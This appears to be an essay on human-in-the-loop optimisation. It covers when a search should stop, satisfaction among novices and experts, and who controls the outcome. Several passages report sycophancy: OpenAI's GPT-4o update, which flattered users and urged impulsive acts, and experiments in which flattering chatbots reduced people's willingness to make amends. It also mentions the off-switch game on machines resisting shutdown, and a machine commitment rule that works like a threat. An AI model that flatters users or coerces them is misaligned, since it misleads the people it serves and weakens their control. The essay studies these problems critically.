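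The only difference Ou and colleagues report is that experienced users kept the simplified surface closer to the original. But their coefficient for that distance is positive (0.003, p = .046), which would normally mean that the surfaces were further apart. The difference may also be due to chance. With 15 independent measures and no real differences, at least one p-value would fall below .05 about 54% of the time.

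It is also unclear how much anybody's answers affected the summaries. Neither their length nor their overlap scores improved measurably over the rounds, even though the optimiser replaced quasi-random choices after the first four. The researchers nevertheless claim in their discussion that both groups improved the measures. The summariser may write equally good summaries whatever people answer. The researchers could have tested this by running the search with Ou's generator of random choices, but they did not. If the generator had done as well as the novices, it would make little sense to credit the novices with expert-level performance.

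People's ratings rose by 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.04 over 20 rounds. If the five labels are evenly spaced, that is less than a sixth of the step from "fair" to "good". The optimiser's estimates of utility did not rise significantly. They were slightly higher for experienced users than for novices (by 0.03, p = .042), although the experienced users said they were less satisfied. The rise in ratings and the difference between the groups are both statistically significant, but they are probably less certain than they look. The statistics imply about 3,600 data points, or 20 for each of the 180 searches, even though people could stop well before round 20.

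Even if novices and experienced users did get equally good results, assumption 5 could still hold for each person. An experienced user may give lower scores overall and still be happier with a better model than with a worse one, which is all the optimiser needs. The study does show that the same score can mean different things from different people. The researchers could test the assumption directly by checking whether each person was most satisfied with the best of their own three results.

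### Criteria that novices do not apply

Ou and colleagues use the idea of a Pareto front to explain the fall in satisfaction. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The front consists of the versions that no other version dominates, and among these a gain on one measure means a loss on another. Versions X (quality 0.9, polygon reduction 0.5) and Y (0.6 and 0.9) can both lie on the front. Both dominate a version with 0.6 and 0.5, so that version cannot be on it.

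On this account, novices have few criteria in mind and are content with a result that may fall short of the front. Experienced users apply criteria that the machine does not optimise, so they still see flaws when the machine has reached the front by its own measures. They keep looking and end up dissatisfied.

Someone who checks more things will indeed find more faults, but extra criteria do not push a good version off the front. Suppose an artist also cares about regular edges. To dominate X on all three criteria, another version must at least match X on quality and reduction. If X was on the front for those two, only a version that ties with it on both can do so. Apart from such ties, every version on the machine's front is also on the artist's. The artist who dislikes X wants a different compromise, perhaps a version with quality 0.8, reduction 0.5 and perfect edges, which X would dominate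 if edges did not count.

An optimiser that learns from rankings should be able to find that version. It isn't given the researchers' measures, and if an artist keeps ranking regular edges first, it should learn to favour them. The settings it can adjust are more likely to limit it. The summariser had four, which control the length of a summary and the randomness of its wording. Ou reproduces a football summary from one of the searches that says "Real Madrid beat Real 2-1", though Real and Real Madrid are the same club. A reader who follows football will notice the error, but no setting controls whether a summary is true. If flaws like this caused the dissatisfaction, the sixth assumption failed, which is that the optimiser can produce a result the user wants.

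Both forms of the explanation predict that experienced users will search longer. If each criterion independently rejects half of all versions, a person with two criteria accepts one version in four, or about one per round, while a person with five accepts one in 32, or one every eight rounds. Experienced users did take significantly more rounds with photographs (p = .008), but not with summaries (p = .953) or 3D models (p = .751). Only one of the three tasks therefore supports the paper's general claim that novices finish sooner.

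The round counts are a rough test, however. Nobody could stop in the first four rounds, so the counts hide any difference between someone who would have accepted a result in round one and someone who would have waited until round four. To stop before round 20, people had to press a button labelled "I'm satisfied", even if they had given up.

The time people took to decide gives the explanation little support, because the explanation fits a difference in either direction. Experienced users decided faster than novices with photographs and 3D models but slower with summaries, although the result for summaries was borderline (p = .051). The researchers attribute both differences to the extra flaws that experienced users notice, which can make a decision harder or easier.

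A simpler possibility is that experienced users compare the result with what they could have made by hand. Researchers could test this by asking them to point out flaws in the result. If independent judges confirm those flaws, the users' dissatisfaction is evidence about the result. Ou and colleagues suggest that designers treat experts' dissatisfaction as a sign that the underlying algorithm needs work. This is good advice, but designers can't tell what to fix from a low score without a reason.

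### An update that users liked

Differences between people matter more when a company pools the ratings of many users to train one system. Experts are then a small minority, and a flaw that only they notice barely changes the average. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it began withdrawing three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

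OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

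An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the totals are

$$0.8-0.3w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6+0.3w.$$

Training favours the frank answer when $w$ is below $1/3$ and flattery when it is above. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That reason supports using ratings to find faults more than it supports rewarding a model for approval.

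OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and now says this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over doubts like the expert testers', even when user trials look good.

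In this case, a few dissatisfied experts saw a problem that a larger number of satisfied users missed. But this is only one case, and people know about it because it went badly. The company does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. It also has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

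### Flattery and judgement

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that people rate flattering answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

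In the first experiment, people who read the affirming reply rated themselves about 2 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who read the critical one. The gap was about 1.5 points in the second experiment and 1 point in the third, which used live chats. People who received affirming replies were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right, by 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. Yet they thought the affirming replies were better. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that affirming replies were rated about 9% higher in quality in both.

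A warm, human-sounding reply did not affect people's judgement significantly more or less than a neutral one. Telling them that a person had written it made no significant difference either. So a company could not solve the problem by making its chatbot sound more detached.

The comparison has limits. Each participant got only one kind of reply, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the live chats nobody knows who was at fault, and some of those who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers also asked immediately afterwards what people intended to do, but did not check whether they later apologised. The problem for training remains, because the replies that contradicted the community's verdict got higher ratings, and a program rewarded for ratings would learn to write more of them.

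People do not seem to choose flattery because they mistake it for better advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

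People can also recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), average sycophancy ratings for chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy were 2.3 standard deviations apart. An overall quality rating loses this information because it combines how useful the answer was with how pleasant it was to read. A company that asked about the two separately could reward usefulness alone.

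*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to score how much various chatbots flattered and agreed with users, and found no substantial increase over time, despite the incentive to flatter. Developers may be counteracting the influence of ratings, as OpenAI says it now does.

### When taste is all that matters

For a personal choice, however, such as the colours of a photograph for someone's own bedroom wall, a good result is simply one that the person likes. An optimiser that aims at anything else imposes someone else's preferences on them. An expert may find the picture too orange, but that difference in taste doesn't make the picture flawed.

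The reply is right about the bedroom wall, and it weakens the case against the novices in the photo task, whose satisfaction may have been well founded. It also counts against training on pooled ratings, since the colours that please most people may not please a particular person. OpenAI similarly concedes that a single default cannot capture every preference of 500 million weekly users.

Even so, a person can be satisfied with a result without having found the one they would like best. A satisficer who stops at a photo they would score 7 might have scored another one 9, though they may reasonably decide that a better photo isn't worth more rounds. A rating at the end of the search also only predicts how much they will like the photo while they live with it, and they may tire of it within a week.

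Few of the tasks here depend on taste alone. Ou and colleagues chose tasks that lie between pure preferences, such as a favourite colour, and problems that a machine can solve without a person. A summary can be pleasant to read but false, and a 3D model has to run on the customer's hardware, whatever the artist thinks of it.

Conversations with chatbots are harder to classify. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users felt ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, while others valued its support in difficult times. When a person wants comfort after a bad day, comforting them is most of what a good answer can do. If the same person asks whether they owe a friend an apology, the answer also affects the friend, who doesn't get to rate it.

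## When the search should stop

A satisficer who keeps a photo they would score 7 has stopped too early if further rounds would have been worth the time and effort to them.

Write $b$ for the value of the best result so far and $c$ for what one more round costs the person in time and effort, measured in the same units. Let $V$ be the value the person can expect to end up with if they take that round and then continue only for as long as it pays, minus the cost of any later rounds. The next round is then worth

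$$V-b-c.$$

A stop is premature if this number is positive, and overdue if the search continued while it was negative. Both judgements depend on what the person and the program could have known at the time, so an extra round that produces nothing was not necessarily a mistake. $V$ also includes the value of what a round makes possible later, so four ugly versions can be worth looking at if the artist's ratings of them lead to good ones in the next round.

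Researchers can seldom tell from a search log whether the search ended at the right time. An artist who closes a session after one round, as the field artists did 415 times, may have found a good version or given up. Either decision may be premature, because the next round might have produced a much better version, or the algorithm might have handled the model the artist gave up on. Asking artists why they stopped (accepted, gave up, ran out of time) would distinguish success from abandonment, but not a timely stop from a premature one, because nobody sees what the next round would have produced. To detect premature stops, researchers could take a random sample of people who have just stopped, pay them to do two more rounds, and count how many exchange their result for a new one. The payment people demand would also give a rough estimate of $c$.

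### How good is good enough

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a search problem, and his solution gives a simple rule for when to stop. In the problem, Pandora has several closed boxes. Each holds a prize of unknown value and costs something to open. She may open them in any order, stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found.

Suppose that every box costs $c$ and that the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution. If her best prize so far is worth $b$, one more box brings an expected gain of $\mathbb{E}[\max(X-b,0)]$, where $X$ is the new prize, since she keeps the old one if the new one is worse. This gain shrinks as $b$ grows. The reservation value $z$ is the point at which it equals the cost:

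$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-z,0)]=c.$$

Below $z$ she should open another box, and from $z$ upwards she should stop. If the prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

$$\int_z^1 (x-z)\,dx=\frac{(1-z)^2}{2}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=1-\sqrt{2c}.$$

Let the boxes be versions of a 3D model, shown one at a time. If the effort of looking at each version takes 0.02 off the value of the result, the reservation value is 0.8. If the artist is tired and the effort takes off 0.08, the reservation value is 0.6. A version worth 0.7 is therefore good enough for the tired artist but not for the fresh one, and both are rational. On average, the fresh artist looks at five versions and ends up with one worth 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting the effort. The tired one looks at two or three and ends up with one worth 0.8, or 0.6 after subtracting the effort. Satisficing is the best policy here, provided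 the artist's threshold for "good enough" is the reservation value $z$.

An artist should lower their standard as they tire during the search. A result scoring 0.7 that they rejected in round two may be acceptable by round eight, so they need a way to get it back. Ou and colleagues suggest a timeline of saved results, mainly to help people compare versions across rounds, but it would also let the artist retrieve rejected results.

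Weitzman's rule also covers boxes that differ, each with its own reservation value. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation value first, and stops when her best prize is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every closed box. Suppose one version is sure to be worth between 0.6 and 0.8, while another is worth 1 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If inspecting a version costs 0.02, the safe version has a reservation value of about 0.71 and the risky one 0.9. She should inspect the risky one first, although its average value is far lower, because she can still turn to the safe one if the risky one is worth nothing.

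The artist's opinion of one version changes the optimiser's estimates for similar versions, so the proposals are not independent. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes Bayesian optimisation with a cost per sample as a Pandora's box problem with correlated boxes. Weitzman's proof that the rule is optimal does not extend to correlated boxes.

### When later rounds differ from earlier ones

Unlike Pandora, who knows the distribution of prizes, an artist has to guess it, usually from the versions seen so far. After several poor rounds they may conclude that quality never exceeds 0.7. At a cost of 0.02, their reservation value then drops to 0.53, and they should accept a version worth 0.55 that they turned down earlier. This is sensible if the optimiser has reached its limit, but premature if it was only exploring. In Ou's later experiments, the first four rounds were quasi-random samples, so people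 could infer little from them about how good the fifth would be.

A program that looks only one round ahead can make the same mistake. Suppose each round costs 0.02. The next round has an expected gain of only 0.01, because the optimiser will mostly use it to learn, but what it learns will raise the expected gain of the following round to 0.05. The program would therefore stop. Over two rounds, though, the artist can expect to gain 0.06 for a cost of 0.04, so the search should continue. If each round cost 0.04, the two would cost 0.08 and stopping would be right.

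Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, turn this reasoning into a test. With $g_1$ as the expected gain of the next step and $g_2$ as the best expected gain available after it, they calculate

$$(g_1-c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g_2-c,\,0)\big].$$

If the one-step rule would stop but this sum is positive, stopping is premature, provided the program's model is right. In tests on tuning machine-learning systems, where each step trains one candidate a little further, the correction improved the outcome on two of three benchmarks when costs were low. When costs were high, the plain one-step rule was about as good in most settings.

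None of these tests used human judgements. A person's time is limited, which is a reason to use the simple rule. But an optimiser that works with a person starts with almost no data, and its first rounds are useful mainly for what it learns from them.

A change of objective alters the value of results the person already has. Versions X and Y again have quality 0.9 and 0.6, and polygon reduction 0.5 and 0.9. If each round subtracts 0.03 from the value of the result, the reservation value is about 0.76. When the artist puts a weight of 0.4 on quality, Y is worth 0.78 and they should stop. If the weight then moves to 0.7, Y falls to 0.69, which is no longer enough, but X rises from 0.66 to 0.78. If the new objective doesn't change how well new versions tend to score, the reservation value stays the same, and the artist should take X and stop. After a change of objective, the optimiser should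 therefore rescore the versions it has already shown before it proposes more.

### Stopping rules and their failures

**The person declares satisfaction.** Only the person feels the burden of another round, which is a strong reason to leave the decision to them. But the rule assumes that they can also judge how much another round would improve the result. Someone who has seen only exploratory rounds will tend to stop too early, as will someone who overlooks a flaw, like the artist who never turned the wheel round. A maximiser will tend to stop too late. Satisficing does make the process end with a sub-optimal outcome, as Ou and colleagues write, but stopping there is not premature if a better outcome would not have been worth the extra effort. The novices' higher satisfaction does not show that they stopped at the right time.

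Most runs of Bayesian optimisation end after **a fixed budget** of evaluations, according to Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*. In the example with evenly spread quality and a cost of 0.02 per version, the best fixed budget is six versions. This leaves the artist with an average of 0.74 after costs, compared with 0.80 under the reservation-value rule. The artist has to keep looking even after an excellent first version, and has to stop after the sixth even if all six were poor. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, also object that a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a result close to the best. But it needs no model of the person, so it still works when such a model would be wrong. Wilson recommends a large budget as a backstop to more refined rules.

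A search can stop when the expected improvement falls below a threshold, which designers used to pick by hand. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the threshold should equal the cost of the next sample, so that the program stops when no candidate is expected to improve on the best result by more than it costs to evaluate. This is Weitzman's rule, recalculated after every answer. They prove that, on average and after costs, a search under this rule does no worse than stopping after the first sample. This is a weak guarantee, but they note that many other combinations of search method and stopping rule fail to meet it in practice. Their rule ranked among the best three of seven rules on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on the cost and on how the program chose its samples. On a second benchmark, two cruder rules did better on two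 of the three datasets.

To use the rule with an artist, a designer has to put time and improvement in the same units. Xie and colleagues give the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to improve a program's accuracy by 0.01. An artist's latent utility is measured in units of the noise in their choices, and few artists could say how many minutes one unit is worth. Early estimates also fluctuate enough to trigger false stops, so Xie and colleagues don't let the rule stop a search during the first 20 evaluations in their main experiments. The average optimised field search showed about 16 versions, so it would have ended before the rule could stop it.

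**A bound on regret.** Regret here is the gap between the result in hand and the best possible one. Wilson's program stops when it has found a result $x$ for which

$$P\big(f^{*}-f(x)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $f(x)$ is the utility of the result and $f^{*}$ the highest utility that any setting can reach. To estimate this probability, the program draws many possible utility functions from its Gaussian process, finds the peak of each, and counts how often $x$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of it.

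The rule worked well when the program had the correct model. In one set of test problems with four parameters and little noise, 99% of searches succeeded. The median search reached a good enough point after 27 evaluations and stopped after 64, so more than half of a typical search went into confirming a result the program already had. When the program had to estimate the model's settings from the data, it stopped at about the same time but succeeded in only 88% of searches, below the 95% target. In a third of searches on a standard function with six parameters, the program overestimated how smooth the function was and settled on an inferior solution.

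Wang and colleagues stop the search when an upper limit on the regret falls below $\varepsilon$. Their program always proposes the setting with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the estimated utility plus $\sqrt{\beta}$ times its uncertainty $s$. Because no other setting has a higher optimistic estimate, the standard analysis shows that the regret is at most about $2\sqrt{\beta}\,s$, with high probability. Wang and colleagues use a tighter version of this limit. The guarantee assumes that the utility is a draw from the program's Gaussian process, which nobody can check for an artist.

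Neither of these rules considers the resources each evaluation uses. Xie and colleagues found that rules based on regret bounds often use too many, so they would tend to end the search too late when a person is involved. A small regret also does not mean the result is good. If no setting produces clean edges, the least bad version has a regret of zero. Reporting a small regret would still be useful, because an artist who learns that the algorithm has reached its limit can switch to another tool.

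**Minimax regret.** The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues, who work on how programs should elicit preferences, use a more cautious rule that involves no probabilities. The program keeps the set $U$ of all utility functions that fit the person's answers. For each available result, it works out how far that result could fall short in the worst case:

$$\mathrm{MR}(x)=\max_{u\in U}\,\max_{x'}\,\big[u(x')-u(x)\big].$$

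The program recommends the result with the smallest possible shortfall in the worst case, and stops asking questions when that shortfall is no greater than a set tolerance. Suppose the artist must choose between X and Y, and the program has no information about how much weight to give quality. X could fall short of Y by 0.4 if only reduction matters, and Y could fall short of X by 0.3 if only quality matters, so the program recommends Y. The artist then says that quality matters at least as much as reduction. X can now fall short by at most 0.05, so the program switches to X and can stop if the tolerance is 0.05.

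If the tolerance equals the effort of answering a question, the program cannot stop too early, because no further answer could gain the artist more than the worst-case regret. This holds only for results already on the program's list, and only if every answer was correct. In the basic version, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the artist's true utility. The worst-case regret can also stay large because of weights that hardly any artist has, so the program asks too many questions.

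**Stable answers.** A program can repeat earlier questions and stop when the answers no longer change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing two versions with a utility gap of 1 gives the same answer twice 61% of the time. They pass a test of three such repeats 22% of the time, while somebody tossing a coin passes 12.5% of the time. Most sincere people would therefore fail the test and have to continue the search. A pass is weak evidence of a real preference, since a sincere person is less than twice as likely to pass as the coin-tosser. With a gap of 3, the sincere person passes about 75% of the time, but there was little doubt about those comparisons to begin with. Habit can also produce stable answers, as with the EvalGen user who copied earlier grades. And an artist who always prefers A to B might still prefer a version that the optimiser has not shown yet.

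### Language models that answer too early

A language model makes a stopping decision in each turn of a conversation, when it either asks for more information or answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

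Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the models got an instruction in pieces over several turns, they scored 39% lower on average than when they got it all at once. Models that got all the pieces together, as a list, kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of it came from unreliability, with a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points out of 100. Laban and colleagues give early answers as one of four causes. The models guess missing details, then rely on their guesses even after the user has supplied the facts. Restating all the pieces in a final turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, still below the 93 it scored on complete instructions.

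After an early answer, the simulated user kept revealing pieces until the model answered correctly or no pieces were left. A wrong guess therefore carried no direct penalty, but it harmed the model's later answers. A real user who trusted the first answer would stop there and be worse off.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that a model given an incomplete request assumes the user means what a typical user would mean, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of the lost performance. On this view, answering early is a reasonable policy that fails for unusual users. It could be the right policy if most people leave out nothing important and can easily correct a wrong answer.

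*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found that models that interpret images gave 62% of their first answers in the first two fifths of the conversation. But the instructions required either an answer or one clarifying question in every turn, which encourages guessing. Showing that answering early causes the errors would require controlling the turn in which a model answers, which the paper leaves to future work.

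*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that newer models stop asking too soon. The study tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash on problems with one or more missing facts. The model could request one fact per turn and decided when to answer. The researchers recorded separately whether the model had collected enough facts to determine the answer and whether its answer was right. This matters because a lucky guess can hide a premature stop. On an earlier medical benchmark, for example, one model answered 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information it started with.

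Models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They solved these problems when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so they failed because they had asked too few questions. A bad first question did little harm to models that kept looking for relevant facts.

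In one of the paper's examples, an animal that swims may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Ruling out gills leaves three animals, and if they are equally likely, the model's guess will be right a third of the time. Asking whether the animal lays eggs raises that to two thirds, and asking about feathers then settles any remaining doubt. Answering straight after the question about gills is premature unless the penalty for each further question is more than 40% of the value of a correct answer.

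Agents that carry out tasks have to decide when a task is finished, and they can also fail to close it. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the model GPT-OSS wrote its answer as ordinary text in 56% of dialogues and never issued the command that closes a task, so the task stayed open even if the work was complete. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. This is weak evidence of early commitment, because each follow-up was a separate request and the scoring method may have caused some of the decline.

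Training can apparently change much of this behaviour. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31%, then trained models to do as well when a request arrives in pieces as when it arrives whole. This closed 75–100% of the gap, though the smallest model got worse at complete requests. A model trained too hard to avoid early answers could start asking needless questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) can help catch both errors because it labels 1,661 points in conversations as either still underspecified or answerable. About a fifth of the original conversations contained everything needed early on, so a model that always waits will also make mistakes.

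### Ending the search or recommending an end

A designer who has chosen a stopping rule must still decide whether to let the program act on it. Suppose the program correctly estimates the quality of future versions but subtracts only 0.02 for the effort each one takes the artist. The artist is tired, and the correct figure is 0.08. The artist already has a version worth 0.7, but the program continues until it finds one worth at least 0.8, which takes five more versions on average. The artist ends up with an average of 0.9 minus 0.4 for effort, or 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 from stopping. Now suppose the program subtracts 0.08 when the artist is fresh and the correct figure is 0.02. It ends the search at a version worth 0.65, although continuing would have been worth 0.8 on average, after subtracting effort.

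A program that recommends stopping but leaves the decision to the artist avoids both errors, if the artist knows how much time and effort another round would take. The recommendation is more useful if it comes with the program's estimate of how much the next round would add. Ou and colleagues suggest showing people whether the optimiser is exploring or refining, mainly to keep them from judging by earlier examples. With the same information, an artist in round three would know to expect poor versions and that better ones may follow.

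People who approve nearly every command from a coding agent may also accept nearly every recommendation to stop. The program would then effectively decide when the search ends, even if its model is bad. Each recommendation also takes attention, so the program should make it once, when its rule is first met, and repeat it only if something relevant changes. Estimates of what the next round will bring may also be biased, since a company that earns money from each round has a reason to overstate them, and a company that pays for the computing has a reason to understate them.

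It makes sense for the program to end the search automatically when the person has set the limit in advance or has left the session. This does little harm if the program saves the search, because the person can resume it with a click. The person should be able to stop the search at any time, whether or not it can also end automatically. In AI safety theory, the off-switch game models whether a machine would have reason to resist being stopped.

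A language model can also recommend ending the search, while leaving the decision to the user, by giving a provisional answer and listing its assumptions. The user can then accept the answer or correct an assumption without first going through a series of questions. Experiments by Laban and colleagues suggest that the model may keep relying on its provisional answer after a correction, so it would be safer to restate all the requirements and have the model answer again from scratch.

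## What it means for the person to control the outcome

A person who decides when the search stops may still have little influence on what it produces. They have effective control of the outcome if it depends on their considered judgement, so that a different judgement would have led to a different outcome. A judgement is considered if the person looked properly before making it and would stand by it after learning what the optimiser had left out.

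People can be present, approve the result, feel in charge or bear the responsibility and still lack effective control. In the expertise experiment, Ou reports that participants at every skill level thought they had given the AI clear feedback, but the summaries did not measurably improve over the rounds, so feeling in charge is poor evidence of having an effect.

Designers also limit what a person can control. An artist may determine which model the algorithm produces, but only within the range allowed by the nine parameters its designers chose. Ou argues that the user of such a system can only move along the algorithm's Pareto front.

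### Three difficult cases

Suppose a developer approves all 50 commands that a coding agent proposes. Even though they changed nothing, they had control if they read each command and would have refused a dangerous one, but not if they would have approved anything. The log would contain the same 50 approvals in both cases, so finding out which is true requires a test like the one in which Anthropic inserted a dangerous command.

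Someone who can only veto controls whether a proposal goes ahead, but not what it is. How much influence a veto gives depends on what happens after a refusal. An artist who can keep rejecting versions until a good one appears has a lot of influence, though it may take many rounds. If the same artist must deliver something within the hour, they will accept almost any version, so the veto makes little difference.

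The artist who saw only light models and came to love them made the final choice using their own judgement, and may stand by it even after seeing what the optimiser left out. Whether they had control depends on how the search would have ended for artists who began with different objectives. If all of them would have ended up with a light model, the optimiser determined the outcome. The artist had some control if different objectives would have led to different models, even though the search changed what they wanted. This test allows for people who need to see results before they know what they want. But nobody can run it on a single artist, and it gives no answer for someone who began without an objective.

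### How much of the computation depends on the person

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a similar test to classify systems that involve people. They borrow it from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In that field, an oracle machine is an idealised program that can ask an outside source, the oracle, a question and continue with the answer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues treat the person as the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the program before it produces anything does not count as a different output.

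This gives three classes, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner.

| Set-up | What the person can change | Counterpart in computability theory | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Nothing, except by stopping the program | Total function (the output doesn't depend on the oracle) | Shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | The output, by answering one real query at the end | Many-one reduction | Offers several routes, from which the driver picks |
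| Involved interaction | The course of the computation, through real queries with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction | Asks about the trip as it goes along, and may end up suggesting the train |

The 3D system belongs in the last class, provided the artist's ratings affect what it proposes. A fixed series of questions does not, because the program could instead list every combination of answers and ask the person to pick one. The two are equivalent in theory, but twenty yes-or-no questions would produce a list of more than a million options, which Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge nobody could use. The boundary is therefore a little artificial. The lab study's cap of 11 rounds takes the 3D system out of the last class, and so would a cap of 100, which an artist would hardly notice.

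These classes measure how much influence a set-up allows, which is different from effective control. A user who answers many real queries at random changes the result with every answer, but the result doesn't depend on their judgement. A person with only a veto receives no real queries but may still prevent a disaster. Chiodo and colleagues mention this safety role but still recommend that the law require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction.

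A set-up can also belong to a lower class than it seems. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered lenders who relied heavily on an agency's credit score. An employee could in principle have decided differently, but looked only at the score. The court treated this as a solely automated decision, and Chiodo and colleagues class it as trivial monitoring that looks like endpoint action.

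### Blame without control

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories, only one of which is about the person's own performance. The AI may malfunction. The workflow may give the person too little time, power or support. The interface may present incomplete or confusing information. The person may be tired, biased or afraid to object. Finally, laws and social expectations may be unreasonable.

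Their example of the 2019 Notre-Dame fire shows how such failures combine, although the alarm system did not use AI. The alarm sent the message "fire", without an exact location, to an unsupervised employee on his third day. A guard then climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. It had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the employee behind the wheel only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a human reaction time. According to Chiodo and colleagues, legal liability fell on the employee, not Uber. They cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means that the person absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and the faulty system stays in place.

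The argument is right about the warning, since no judgement made in the last 0.2 seconds could have changed the outcome. But the employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, for about six seconds. Someone watching the road might have braked in time, so this is not a clear example of harm the person could not have prevented. However, Uber had relied on someone to stay alert after 19 minutes with nothing to do. It makes sense to hold both the employee and Uber responsible for what each could have changed.

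Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might learn from British asbestos cases. When nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer, each employer paid in proportion to how much it had exposed the worker to asbestos. A similar approach would let a court divide liability between a company and its operator without deciding exactly who caused the accident.

That question becomes harder as the person gets more involved, because each answer changes the next question, which may in turn change the next answer. Chiodo and colleagues call the resulting trade-off between influence and explanation unavoidable. Good logs would reduce it, because a developer could rerun a search from round three with a different rating and see what the program would have proposed in round four. To continue past that point, someone would have to guess how the artist would have rated the new versions.

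### How the learning rule decides who controls the result

A person can answer every question carefully and still not control the outcome, because it also depends on how the machine uses the answers. Suppose a person chooses a number $h$ and a machine chooses a number $m$. Both want the numbers to add up to 2, and each pays for its own contribution:

$$c_{\text{person}}=(h+m-2)^2+h^2,\qquad c_{\text{machine}}=(h+m-2)^2+m^2.$$

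For any fixed $m$, the person does best with $h=(2-m)/2$, which is half the difference between 2 and $m$. The result then depends on the machine's rule.

| What the machine does | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the person's optimum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Serves itself, but lets the person commit first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Serves itself, as the person does | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
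| Serves itself and commits first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Commits to the rule $m=2(h-2)$ | 1.8 | −0.4 | 3.60 | 0.52 |

A machine that commits first can contribute little, because the person will make up half the shortfall. The last rule works like a threat. Whenever the person contributes less than 2, the machine subtracts twice the difference, so the person does almost all the work. In every row, the person has the same goal and makes the best choice available.

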